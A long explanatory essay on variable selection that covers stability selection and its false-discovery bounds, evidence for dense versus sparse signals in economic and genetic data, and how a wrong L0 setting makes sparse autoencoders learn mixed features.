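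In a broader set of simulations, Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that stability selection recovered at least as many real variables without error as the underlying method did. The gains were often large when variables were correlated. When variables were independent, the two methods did about equally well, so there is no clear reason to expect stability selection to avoid the false discoveries that Su, Bogdan and Candès found in that setting.

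### Does the bound hold when its assumptions fail?

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also tested the bound with real gene and DNA measurements and artificial outcomes, so exchangeability probably failed but they knew the relevant variables. Stability selection found almost as many real variables as cross-validation, with far fewer false ones, and the number of false selections stayed close to or below the intended limit. (They give this limit as 2.5, although the formula yields 4 for their settings.)

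Later results are more mixed. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) reports simulations with the bound set to one false selection. The actual average was 0.20 for the lasso, 1.27 for the group lasso, which selects variables in predefined groups, and 4.95 for a more elaborate method of the same family. Results also varied widely by type of data, with one type producing 12.95 false selections on average and three others fewer than 0.01. A bound that is far too cautious on most data sets can thus fail badly on others, and an analyst with one data set has no direct way to tell which kind it is.

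Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions. Their version draws the half-samples in complementary pairs, so the two halves of each pair share no observations. The proof above then applies directly to the half-samples the analyst draws, even if there is only one pair. The original theorem strictly requires every possible half-sample, which is infeasible with more than a handful of observations.

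To do without the assumptions, Shah and Samworth changed what the bound counts. Call a variable low-probability if the lasso selects it from a half-sample with probability at most θ. They proved that

E(low-probability variables kept) ≤ θ/(2π − 1) × E(low-probability variables selected from one half-sample)

With 1,000 variables, 50 selections per half-sample and θ set to the average selection probability of 5%, a cut-off of 0.6 keeps at most a quarter of the low-probability variables that a single run would select. This bound holds for any data and any selection method. But *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out that it no longer limits the number of false variables. The bound excludes irrelevant variables that the lasso selects often, because they are not low-probability. Shah and Samworth consider this unavoidable, because resampling can only show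 which variables a method tends to select.

They also made the bound less cautious. Markov's inequality is exact only in an extreme case, where the share of splits with a double selection is always either zero or 2π − 1. In simulations the distribution of this share usually tails off smoothly, and assuming that it does allows a lower cut-off for the same error. They applied both bounds to the activity of 1,908 genes in 62 samples of colon tissue, some cancerous and some normal, allowing an expected 0.5 errors. The original bound kept 1.1 genes on average, and models built on them misclassified about 22% of the samples. The tighter bound kept 5.1 genes on average, and models built on those misclassified about 16%.

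### Stable but wrong

Resampling changes which observations the lasso is fitted to, but not the variables or their correlations. If the lasso selects a variable because of these correlations rather than by chance, it will select it again in most half-samples. The irrelevant blended variable in Zhao and Yu's example would therefore have a selection probability close to 1.

Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026), in *2D Stability Selection*, call such results "stable but wrong". They simulated 100 observations of 1,000 variables, of which one had a strong effect and four had weak effects. Ten irrelevant variables were correlated with these five strongly enough to violate the irrepresentable condition (a total of 1.153, against a limit of 1). On average, the lasso selected the irrelevant variables in 47% of half-samples and the weak but real ones in 56%. A cut-off of 60% would reject most of both groups,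 and one low enough to keep the weak effects would leave almost no margin for excluding the irrelevant variables.

The same limit applies to retraining a sparse autoencoder from new random starts, rebuilding a circuit on resampled prompts, and any other check by repetition. An error that comes from the method or the structure of the data can repeat as reliably as a correct result.

The randomised lasso is a partial remedy. In each run, it multiplies the penalty on every variable by a random factor, for example 1 or 2 with equal probability. Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrate it with two independent variables that have equal effects and an irrelevant variable x₃ that has correlation ρ with each of them. When ρ is above 0.5, the irrepresentable condition fails and the ordinary lasso always includes x₃. With random factors f₁, f₂ and f₃ on the three penalties, the condition for keeping x₃ out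 becomes

ρ(f₁ + f₂) < f₃

If ρ is 0.6, this condition fails whenever f₃ is 1. When f₃ is 2, it fails only if both other factors are also 2. It therefore holds for three of the eight equally likely combinations, and with plenty of data the selection probability of x₃ falls from 1 to about 5/8. The real variables are still selected almost every time, so a cut-off of 0.9 now separates them from x₃. A cut-off of 0.6, at the low end of the range that Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend, does not.

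"Stability Selection" proves that stability selection with the randomised lasso can find the right variables even when the irrepresentable condition fails. The theorem requires that no small group of variables be too close to redundant, and it covers only effects above a certain size. The method may therefore miss small effects, because that minimum size grows with the penalty and the number of real effects.

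Nouraie and colleagues instead perturb the data by adding random noise to the variables before each run. On average, this has the same effect as adding a ridge penalty, which is a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients. In their simulation, noise with half the standard deviation of the variables cut the selection probability of the ten irrelevant variables from 47% to 9%. The selection probability of the weak real variables stayed between 54% and 62% up to a slightly lower noise level. With much more noise, the lasso excluded them too. A lasso with a ridge penalty and no noise also excluded the irrelevant variables, so the improvement seems to come from the penalty rather than the randomness. Nouraie and colleagues also show that the added noise can break the irrepresentable condition where it held before, and an analyst who does not know the true support cannot tell whether the noise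 will help or hurt.

### Correlated variables split the votes

Correlation can also make stability selection drop variables that it should keep. Suppose an outcome depends on a quantity that wasn't measured directly, but the data contain two equally good approximate measurements of it. Only one is needed, so the lasso selects whichever happens to fit slightly better in each half-sample. Each is then selected about half the time, and both may miss the cut-off, a problem statisticians call vote splitting.

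Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that stability selection can rank a weaker predictor above stronger ones. In their small example, the outcome depends on a hidden quantity and, slightly less strongly, on a variable that the researcher measures exactly. The researcher also has two approximate measurements of the hidden quantity, whose errors shrink as the sample grows. The method selects the first two variables on each lasso path. As the sample grows, the selection probability of each approximate measurement tends to ½, while that of the exactly measured variable tends to 1. Stability selection then ranks the exactly measured variable first, although either approximate measurement alone would predict the outcome better.

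In one simulation of 200 observations, ten variables had a correlation of 0.9 with an important hidden quantity, ten others had weaker effects of their own, and 80 were irrelevant. Many of the weaker variables had higher selection probabilities than any of the ten correlated with the hidden quantity. Resampling made the selection more stable, but at most model sizes the variables that stability selection ranked highest predicted new data worse than those that entered first on a single lasso path.

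To remedy this, Faletto and Bien sort the variables into clusters and compute the share of half-samples in which the lasso selects at least one member of each cluster. In the small example, the selection probability of the cluster of two measurements is at least as high as that of the weaker variable. They then represent each selected cluster by a weighted average of its members, for instance with weights proportional to the members' own selection probabilities. Shah and Samworth's bound also holds for clusters.

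The clusters still have to be defined, however. When Faletto and Bien predicted the flowering time of 1,058 lines of thale cress from 1,000 genetic markers, they used an algorithm to group the markers by correlation, with a cut-off of 0.5. Their weighted averages gave the best predictions of all the methods they compared, but the cut-off is another number that an analyst has to choose. Clustering also doesn't solve the problem of irrelevant variables described in the previous section. If a cluster contains a real variable and an irrelevant one that resembles it, a high selection probability for the cluster doesn't show which of the two is real.

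### What the analyst still chooses

Stability selection removes the need to pick one penalty, but the analyst still has to set two of three other quantities: the cut-off π, the number of selections q (and with it the penalty range), and the tolerated number of false selections. The bound then gives the third.

Studies disagree about how much these choices matter. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that results changed very little for cut-offs between 0.6 and 0.9. Shah and Samworth found that changing q also had little effect, as long as they adjusted the cut-off to hold the error bound fixed. In the colon data, they got similar sets of genes with q at 8, 10 and 12. But Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, cite several later studies in which the results were sensitive to the settings, even within the recommended range of cut-offs. Sensitivity probably depends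 on the data. If some selection probabilities are near 1 and the rest near 0, any cut-off between them gives the same result, whereas in the simulation by Nouraie and colleagues, moving the cut-off by a few percentage points would change it.

Several proposals try to reduce the number of choices. Melikechi and Miller score each variable's selection probability and average the score over the whole penalty range, whereas the original method uses only each variable's highest selection probability. The score is zero for probabilities up to ½ and rises steeply above that. This gives a much tighter bound on false selections, and the analyst sets only the tolerated error. The bound still relies on the assumption that the lasso selects no irrelevant variable more often than an average variable, or something close to this, so correlated irrelevant variables remain a problem. *Causal Stability Selection*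 (2026), which adapts the method to finding variables that change a treatment's effect, relies on similar assumptions.

Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, go back to picking a single penalty, but they use stability to pick it. For each penalty, they measure how well the sets selected from different half-samples agree:

Φ = 1 − [average of Πⱼ(1 − Πⱼ) over all p variables] / [(q/p)(1 − q/p)]

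Πⱼ is the selection probability of variable j at that penalty, and q is now the average number of variables selected there. The formula leaves out a small correction for the number of half-samples. Φ is 1 if the lasso always selects the same set and about 0 if it selects variables at random. If it always selected the same three of 500 variables plus a random fourth, Φ would be about 0.75. Their rule is to take the smallest penalty at which Φ reaches 0.75. They borrowed this threshold from guidelines for measuring agreement between raters and call it "somewhat arbitrary".

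In simulations with two real variables among 500, the rule worked well, while the penalty chosen by cross-validation gave selections with poor stability. On a 71-sample version of the riboflavin data, with no genes shuffled, no penalty reached a stability of 0.75, so Nouraie and Muller used a fallback rule. It takes the smallest penalty whose stability is within one standard deviation of the highest value. At that penalty, Φ settled just above 0.2, and only one gene had a selection probability above 0.6. In a study of rats with 3,083 gene measurements, Φ was about 0.15. Values this low are a reason not to trust any list of genes selected from these data, but they do not show whether the real effects are weak, many small effects contribute, or correlated genes are being selected in place of one another.

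*Loss-guided Stability Selection* (Werner, 2022) chooses the cut-off, or the number of variables to keep, by prediction error on held-out data. It does so because the original stability selection can return an empty model on noisy data, where irrelevant variables sometimes have higher selection probabilities than real ones. This makes the choice automatic, but the analyst can no longer set the number of false selections in advance. Werner accepts this, preferring a model with some wrong variables to one that is empty or badly underfitted. For someone who wants to identify the true variables, this brings back the original problem with tuning for prediction.

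No data could determine the tolerated error, unlike the other settings, because it depends on how much a false selection would harm the analyst.

### No guarantee against omissions

The bounds so far limit how many variables stability selection wrongly keeps. Shah and Samworth also proved a bound on how many it wrongly drops, but this applies only to cut-offs below ½, while the bound on wrongly kept variables requires a cut-off above ½, so no cut-off has both. The bound on wrongly dropped variables also covers only those that the lasso often selects from half-samples, so it excludes real effects that the lasso usually misses.

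Stability selection often misses real effects. Melikechi and Miller simulated 150 observations of 200 variables, 15 of which had real effects, and allowed one false selection on average. The original method found two of the 15. With Shah and Samworth's two tighter bounds, it found two and three. The two versions of the new method found six and eight. The version that found eight also made one false selection, and the others made none. In another simulation, with 20 real effects among 1,000 variables, cross-validated lasso found about 14 of them but also selected more than 50 false variables. Stability selection usually made no false selections but found far fewer of the real effects.

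Part of the loss comes from using half the data, since an effect detectable in the full sample can be too weak in a half-sample. Selection probabilities from half-samples are therefore biased estimates of how often the lasso would select a variable from a full sample. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) found a similar bias with the bootstrap, and the bias was about the same with subsamples. Halving the data also halves the maximum number of real effects that the lasso can recover exactly, from about 73 to about 37 with 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent variables.

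The original bound limits the number of variables kept even more directly. If the lasso selects q variables from each half-sample, the selection probabilities add up to q, so at most q/π variables can reach the cut-off π. Together with the theorem, this means that an analyst who tolerates an expected v false selections can never keep more than √(vp) variables, whatever the cut-off and however strong the effects. For the 4,088 riboflavin genes and v = 1, the maximum is 63. In the simulation by Su and colleagues, with 200 equally strong effects among 1,000 variables, it would be 31, so stability selection would miss at least 169 of the effects. To leave room for all 200, the analyst would have to tolerate at least 40 expected false selections. Tighter bounds raise the maximum, but the analyst needs some idea of how many real effects there are to know whether it is high enough.

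## How often are true signals dense, and can data reveal it?

The lasso and stability selection work best when only a few variables matter. A signal is dense when it comes from many small contributions instead. Economists and geneticists have found apparently dense signals often enough that an analyst should not assume sparsity without evidence. It is harder to say how dense a particular signal is, because the answer depends on the analyst's prior assumptions and on the choice of variables.

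### A model that can turn out sparse or dense

A lasso fit cannot settle the question, because the lasso sets coefficients to zero whether or not the truth is sparse. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, used a model that allows both answers. With k candidate predictors, each coefficient βᵢ is

- zero, with probability 1 − q
- a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²γ², with probability q

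σ² is the noise variance. The inclusion probability, q, controls how many predictors matter, and γ² controls how large their effects are. A small γ² shrinks the estimates towards zero without making them exactly zero. The model needs both settings because, without shrinkage, it could avoid overfitting only by excluding predictors, so it would look sparse almost by construction.

The Bayesian method starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. Under the prior, all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, both for q and for the share of variance that the predictors are expected to explain. For standardised predictors, that share is qkγ² / (qkγ² + 1).

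Suppose there are 100 predictors and this share is one half, so that qkγ² = 1. If q is 0.05, about five predictors have effects, with a typical size of 0.45 noise standard deviations. If q is 1, all 100 have effects, with a typical size of 0.1. Both explain the same amount of variance, but a few predictors stand out in the sparse version, while in the dense version none stands out and they predict well together. The posterior can distinguish the two because, with a flat prior, the probability of each model size is proportional to how well models of that size predict each observation from the earlier ones.

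Giannone and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 200 observations and 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 had real effects. When the predictors explained 25% or 50% of the variance, the most probable q was usually close to the truth. When they explained only 5%, the most probable q tended to be near zero, which made the signals look too sparse. A lasso with a standard penalty selected far too few predictors when all 100 mattered.

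### Six economic data sets

They then applied the model to six well-known data sets:

| Outcome | Predictors | Observations | Values of q that the posterior favoured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | Around 0.23 |
| Economic growth by country | 60 | 90 countries | Near 1 |
| US stock market returns above the Treasury bill rate | 16 | 68 years | Highest at 1, but almost flat |
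| Returns of individual US stocks | 144 | About 1.4 million | Intermediate |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very close to 0 |
| Court rulings on government seizure of property | 138 | 312 | Near 1 |

Only the murder data clearly favoured a sparse model. One predictor, squared income, appeared in the model 65% of the time, the next most frequent about 10%, and the others much less. For industrial production, a q of 0.23 corresponds to about 30 of the 130 predictors, but the data did not show which 30. When Giannone and colleagues looked only at low values of q, some predictors stood out more. An analyst who assumes sparsity from the start will therefore see a clearer pattern than the data support.

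When Giannone and colleagues repeatedly fitted the model to part of each data set and predicted the rest, limiting it to five or ten predictors generally reduced accuracy, except when predicting murder rates. Relying on one small model was also usually less accurate than averaging over many.

Later results in finance are mixed. *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) also starts from a flat prior on the probability of inclusion and finds strong support for a dense model of asset prices. A prior that favoured the usual sparse models, with about five factors, worsened performance. In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026), however, sparse selection overtook a dense method once the set of candidates became very large. So a signal that looks dense in one set of candidates may have a good sparse description in a larger one.

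### How much of the result comes from the prior?

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, reanalysed five of the six data sets, leaving out individual stock returns. They point out that including a predictor with a tiny coefficient fits the data almost as well as excluding it. The model may therefore include many predictors that have no effect.

Fava and Lopes tested this by adding two columns of random numbers to each data set. The model included these columns 2% and 4% of the time in the murder data, between 12% and 21% of the time in the industrial production and court data, and about 55% of the time in the economic growth data. In the stock market data it included them 71% and 48% of the time, and one random column ranked third among 18 predictors. The researchers drew the random columns only once per data set, so the exact percentages mean little.

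An inclusion rate near one half is not evidence of density, because the flat prior gives about that rate when the data carry no information. This fits the stock market data, which Giannone and colleagues had already described as uninformative. The court data are stronger evidence. The model included 106 of the 138 real predictors more than half the time but the random columns only about 20% of the time, so it was not including columns indiscriminately.

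But that count depends on the prior too. Fava and Lopes replaced the normal distribution of effects with a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which makes very large effects more likely. The number of court predictors with an inclusion probability above 50% then fell from 106 to 30. For industrial production, only 7 of 130 predictors exceeded 50%.

The new prior isn't neutral either. In a simulation with three real effects among 16 predictors, it included fewer irrelevant predictors at moderate noise but was more likely to miss one of the real effects. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) finds that several common priors differ greatly in how sparse they are before any data are used. The horseshoe, for example, puts most of its probability on cases where at most one coefficient is far from zero.

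As in the original analysis, the murder data look sparse under every prior that Fava and Lopes tried, and they agree that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence. The number of relevant predictors in the other data sets is much less certain.

Fava and Lopes did not retest the forecasts, so the finding that small models predict worse also stands. But that finding does not show that all the predictors in a large model matter. Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, improved forecasts by adding predictors that were pure noise. On economic growth data, adding enough of them cut an unpenalised regression's error from 20.24 with the 60 original predictors to about 1.0, because the noise predictors shrank the coefficients. The model of Giannone and colleagues already shrinks its coefficients, so this effect is probably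 weaker there.

### Tens of thousands of genetic variants

The evidence for dense signals is stronger in genetics. In 1918 the statistician R. A. Fisher showed that many genes with small effects could together produce continuous variation in a trait such as height, as *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* recounts. For most of the following century, nobody knew how many genes were involved. Researchers can now estimate the number with genome-wide association studies, which test variants across the genome for links to a trait.

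According to *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, the strongest variants for a typical trait account for only a small fraction of its heritability (the share of variation due to genetic differences). Most of the heritability comes from tens of thousands of variants, probably acting through thousands of genes. Even a relatively simple trait, the level of urate in the blood, can be affected by very many variants. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* reports that most stretches of 100,000 DNA letters seem to contribute to height. The human genome has about 31,000 such stretches.

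A study can detect this density even when it can't identify the individual variants. Suppose 10,000 out of a million independent variants affect a trait, and each explains 0.005% of the variation, for a total of 50%. In a study of 20,000 people, the estimated effect of each of these variants would typically be about one standard error from zero. The usual cut-off is about 5.5 standard errors, so the study would probably identify none of them. But if each estimate is divided by its standard error and squared, the result averages 2 for these variants and 1 for the others. The average over all million is then 1.01, while chance alone would typically move it by only about 0.0014. The excess is seven times as large, which is strong evidence that many variants matter. (Differences in ancestry can also raise the average, so geneticists have to correct for them.)

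Boyle, Li and Pritchard proposed the omnigenic model in 2017 to explain why so many variants affect one trait. As *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* summarises it, a few core genes act directly on the trait, but almost every gene active in the relevant tissue influences the core genes a little through the cell's regulatory networks. These peripheral genes are so numerous that they account for most of the heritability. Another explanation is that many traits combine several processes. Diabetes, for example, depends on blood lipids, body fat and the cells that produce insulin. *GWAS of three molecular traits* accepts this explanation but argues that it is insufficient, since simple traits are also highly polygenic.

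*The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* calls the omnigenic model well supported. *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* reports objections that the model oversimplifies complex traits and that research should not focus only on core genes. These objections concern the model's explanation and the research priorities that follow from it, not the finding that very many variants contribute to these traits.

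### One cause that looks like ten

If the omnigenic model is right, a trait can be dense in terms of variants but much sparser in terms of the genes that act on it directly. Whether a signal counts as dense therefore depends on which variables the analyst uses to describe it.

A small example makes this exact. A hidden cause f has variance 1 and determines the outcome, so y = f. The analyst cannot observe f but has ten predictors, each equal to f plus independent noise of variance 1:

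xᵢ = f + eᵢ

The predictors are interchangeable, so the best regression gives them all the same weight w. Its error is

y − w(x₁ + … + x₁₀) = (1 − 10w)f − w(e₁ + … + e₁₀)

and the variance of this error is (1 − 10w)² + 10w². It is smallest at w = 1/11, where it equals 1/11. The regression therefore explains 10/11, or 91%, of the variance in y. The best single predictor explains only 50%, and the best five explain 83%. All ten predictors belong in the regression, although there is only one cause. If the analyst replaces the ten predictors with their average, a single variable explains the same 91%.

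Liao and colleagues prove a general version. When a few hidden factors drive both the outcome and many predictors, the sum of the squared regression coefficients tends to zero as informative predictors are added, while the forecasts become as good as if the factors were known. The result does not hold if the outcome also depends on variation specific to one predictor, as it would in the example if y depended on e₁ as well as f. Economic indicators often reflect the same underlying conditions, which may explain much of the density in economic data.

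According to the omnigenic model, changing a peripheral gene slightly changes the trait. In the example, however, changing x₁ does nothing to y, because x₁ only measures the cause. Either case can produce a dense regression, and the coefficients alone do not show which one did.

### Sparse in which variables?

Giannone and colleagues note that an analyst can always make a model sparse after the fact by transforming its variables. In the extreme case, the model's own predictions become the only variable. Asking whether a signal is sparse therefore makes sense only if the variables were chosen without looking at the outcome.

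Only a tiny fraction of the possible descriptions of a signal are sparse. Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, took a model in which one variable carries the whole signal and rotated the variables at random, replacing each with a mixture of all of them. The probability that the signal is still even approximately sparse afterwards is roughly p^(−p/4) for p variables, or less than 10⁻²¹ for 50 variables. So if a signal is sparse in variables chosen beforehand, this is unlikely to be luck, and the variables probably suit the mechanism. Sparsity in a sparse autoencoder is weaker evidence because the autoencoder is trained to find directions that make the activations sparse.

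Much smaller changes also matter, such as which redundant control variables are dropped. Kolesár and colleagues studied an analysis of abortion and crime that used lasso regressions to choose controls. There were about 3 × 10¹² ways to drop the redundant ones. The choice does not affect ordinary least squares, but in a random sample of these options the lasso-based estimate for violent crime ranged from −0.216 to −0.109. Of 47 published papers that used such methods, 76% did not give enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the controls.

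### What a test can and cannot show

Zhu and Bradic (2016), in *Significance testing in non-sparse high-dimensional linear models*, wrote that the sparsity assumption is impossible to check in practice and often fails. Kolesár and colleagues have since developed two tests of it for data with more observations than variables. One compares the errors of a lasso fit with those of ordinary least squares on all the variables. If a few variables account for almost all of the signal, least squares should fit better only by about as much as expected by chance. The other test compares the two methods' estimates of the effect of interest.

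They applied the tests to seven outcomes from three economic studies. At least one test rejected sparsity for six outcomes, and for five they found no way to code the controls that avoided a rejection. The murder data that looked sparse to Giannone and colleagues come from one of these studies. The test did not reject sparsity for murder rates (p = 0.43), but it did for abortion rates (p = 0.004), with nearly the same controls. The same variables can therefore describe one outcome sparsely but not another.

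Failing to reject sparsity does not confirm it, because many small effects can go undetected. Carpentier and Verzelen (2019), in *Optimal Sparsity Testing in Linear regression Model*, worked out what any test could detect when there are at least as many variables as observations. A test can reliably reject the hypothesis that at most k₀ coefficients are nonzero only if the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the k₀ largest, is big enough. When k₀ is small and there are many small extra effects, that sum must be at least roughly 1/√n times the noise variance, where n is the number of observations. No test can reliably detect a smaller sum, however many effects contribute to it. Testing becomes extremely difficult once k₀ is around n / log p, where p is the number of variables, and impossible once k₀ reaches n. The standard guarantees for the lasso also stop holding around n / log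 p.

### The bet on sparsity

In *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2001), Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman argue for using sparse methods even when we don't know whether the truth is sparse, because these methods do well on sparse problems and no method does well on dense ones. They call this the "bet on sparsity".

Suppose a regression has 1,000 perpendicular variables, and everything is measured in units of the standard error of a single least-squares coefficient. The true coefficients are either sparse, with ten effects of size 5 and the rest zero, or dense, with 1,000 normally distributed effects with a standard deviation of 0.5. In both cases their squares add up to about 250, which is also the total squared error from estimating every coefficient as zero. The table gives the expected error of the lasso and of ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero,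 each with its best penalty.

| True coefficients | Lasso | Ridge regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten large effects | 61 | 200 |
| 1,000 small effects | 239 | 200 |

Choosing the lasso over ridge regression lowers the error by 139 if the true signal is sparse and raises it by only 39 if the signal is dense. The increase is small because no method can get the expected error below 200 in the dense case.

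The argument depends on having little data. With sixteen times as many observations, the error in the dense case falls to 50 for ridge regression and about 54 for the lasso, so estimating a dense signal is no longer hopeless.

The bet on sparsity justifies using a sparse method, but not believing that the world is sparse. In *Inducing Sparsity and Shrinkage in Time-Varying Parameter Models*, Huber, Koop and Onorante (2019) use a sparse method without that belief. They first shrink all the coefficients and then set the small ones to zero, and they report benefits in simulations with both sparse and dense signals.

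If the bet fails, someone who only wants forecasts loses little, but someone who wants to know the mechanism loses more. In the dense case above, the lasso with its best penalty selects about 97 variables, and nothing in its output shows that the other 903 matter too.

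## What goes wrong when a sparse autoencoder is too sparse, or not sparse enough?

The lasso selects from fixed columns of data, so leaving out a variable doesn't change what the selected variables mean. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its columns, which are the directions of its latents. If too few latents can be active at once, training can change those directions to compensate for the missing latents, and each latent then represents a mixture of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this with synthetic activations, for which they knew the features and the true L0 (the average number of features active on one input).

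### Five features and a slightly tight budget

The smallest experiment had five features with perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. The experiment used BatchTopK SAEs, which allow a fractional L0.

With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, so that a bad result could not be caused by poor initialization. The SAE still drifted away from it. The latents for the four other features each picked up a positive component of the shared feature, but not of each other's features. When the correlation was −0.4, they picked up a negative component, and when it was zero there was no mixing. The mixing increased as the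 correlation got stronger and as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

Negative components are odd in an explanation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry, which might contain a little of "not Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together. They suspect that mixing also explains some of the disappointing results from steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding a mixed direction changes many features at once, possibly in combinations that did not occur in training.

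### L0 at 5, 11 and 18

A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations. The most common feature was active on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and the true L0 was 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents at three settings:

| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
| --- | --- |
| 5 (too low) | Mixtures in every latent, worst for the most common features |
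| 11 (correct) | All 50 features |
| 18 (too high) | Mixtures in some latents, with many others still correct |

They then compared the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with the correct dictionary, also limited to an L0 of 5, on 100,000 inputs. The correct dictionary had a reconstruction error of 4.88, and the SAE's was 2.73. The correct dictionary leaves out about six of the 11 features active on an average input, and because the features are perpendicular, each omission adds about 0.8 to the error. The SAE's mixed latents recover part of that loss, because a latent that fires for one feature also supplies some of the features that tend to accompany it. Training minimises reconstruction error, so it leads to the wrong dictionary.

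### Why a small tilt always pays

To see where the gain comes from, suppose that feature A is active alone on 30% of inputs, A and B are active together on 10%, and neither is active on the rest. Their directions are perpendicular, and each has strength 1 when active. The SAE can activate only one latent per input, and it uses A's latent whenever A is active.

If that latent points exactly along A, it reproduces A perfectly but misses B on the 10% of inputs that contain both, for an average error of 0.100. If it tilts towards B by an angle θ, the error becomes

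0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the error from adding some B where there is none, and the second is the error from what is still missing when both features are present. The total is lowest near 17°, at 0.070. For a small tilt of θ radians, the first term rises by about 0.3θ² and the second falls by about 0.2θ. The fall is larger than the rise when θ is small enough, so some tilt lowers the total error however rarely B accompanies A.

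Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, for two perpendicular features and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time, the dictionary with the lowest expected error mixes the features. In their numerical example, feature A occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with feature B on another 40%, and a latent made of A and B in the ratio 60 to 40 cuts the error from 0.40 to about 0.15. A more general theorem covers any number of perpendicular features and a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest latents on each input. If A's latent sometimes fires when B is present but B's latent is not among the k largest, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent will leave it, as it did in the five-feature experiment. Both theorems assume that the encoder and decoder use the same directions and that the SAE has no offsets (the b and c of an ordinary SAE).

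These results show the effect of a hard budget on each input, which does not depend on correlation between features. Suppose B also occurs alone on 15% of inputs, where its own latent handles it. A and B are then independent, since 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, but the formula for the tilt stays the same. The experiments, however, found mixing only between correlated features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the mixing to correlation. They also say that anti-correlation reverses the direction of the tilt, but their formula does not give this result, because the gain in it is proportional to the product of two feature strengths, which is always positive.

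The mismatch probably arises because the experiments used BatchTopK SAEs with offsets. BatchTopK applies nearly the same cut-off to every input, so whether B's latent falls below it does not depend on whether A is present. If the features are independent, the missing part of B is then the same on average with or without A, and a constant offset can supply it. Tilting A's latent helps only if B goes missing at a different rate when A is active than when it is not.

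In the worked case, the SAE could use one latent per input, while an average input has only 0.5 active features. A hard cap can still make an SAE mix features if some inputs have more active features than the cap allows. By this argument, a TopK SAE without offsets would mix features slightly even with k equal to the true L0.

### Plots that reward the wrong dictionary

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and they consider the design with the lowest error at a given L0 the best. This makes the choice of L0 look like a matter of preference, since lowering L0 appears only to make the reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

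Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made this plot for the 50-feature data, with one curve for trained SAEs and another for the correct dictionary. The trained SAEs had lower error at every L0 below the true value of 11, including an L0 of 1, where their latents had almost nothing to do with the true features. A training method that always found the true features would therefore look worse on this plot than existing methods at every L0 below 11, and researchers would probably discard it.

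The plots can mislead for other reasons too. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger synthetic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including hierarchies of features, and a true L0 of 34. The best reconstructions came from matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, but these SAEs were poor at recovering the features. When the same features were placed in fewer dimensions, and so overlapped more, matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations even better and recovered the features less well. These SAEs were apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

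Nobody can check recovery directly in a language model, but there too, ranking SAEs by reconstruction disagrees with ranking them by other measures. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which train a series of nested dictionaries, reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but in the usual range of L0 they did best on five of eight measures, mostly tests of whether latents match and separate known concepts.

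### Too low is harder to undo than too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training on the 50-feature data. They moved it steadily to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps and held it there for another 5,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents.

They attribute this to the training objective. At a low L0, gradient descent improves the mixed latents, which settle into a local minimum that is hard to leave after L0 is raised. A high L0 creates no comparable pressure, because the correct dictionary can still reconstruct the inputs perfectly with the surplus latents set to zero.

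At a high L0, incorrect dictionaries can reconstruct activations as well as the correct one. Suppose the latent for feature B points along B minus half of feature A. The SAE can still reproduce B exactly by also activating A's latent at half strength. This uses two latents for one feature, which a high L0 permits but a low one would discourage. The SAE may still learn the correct direction for B, but doing so wouldn't reduce the reconstruction error.

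An analyst who is unsure of L0 and plans to adjust it during training should therefore start with a high value. The choice of SAE design may also make the exact setting matter less. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs, a wide range of penalty weights gave an L0 close to 11. They used clean synthetic data and gave the SAEs as many latents as the data had features, so this may not happen with a language model.

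### Absorption: a general latent that falls silent

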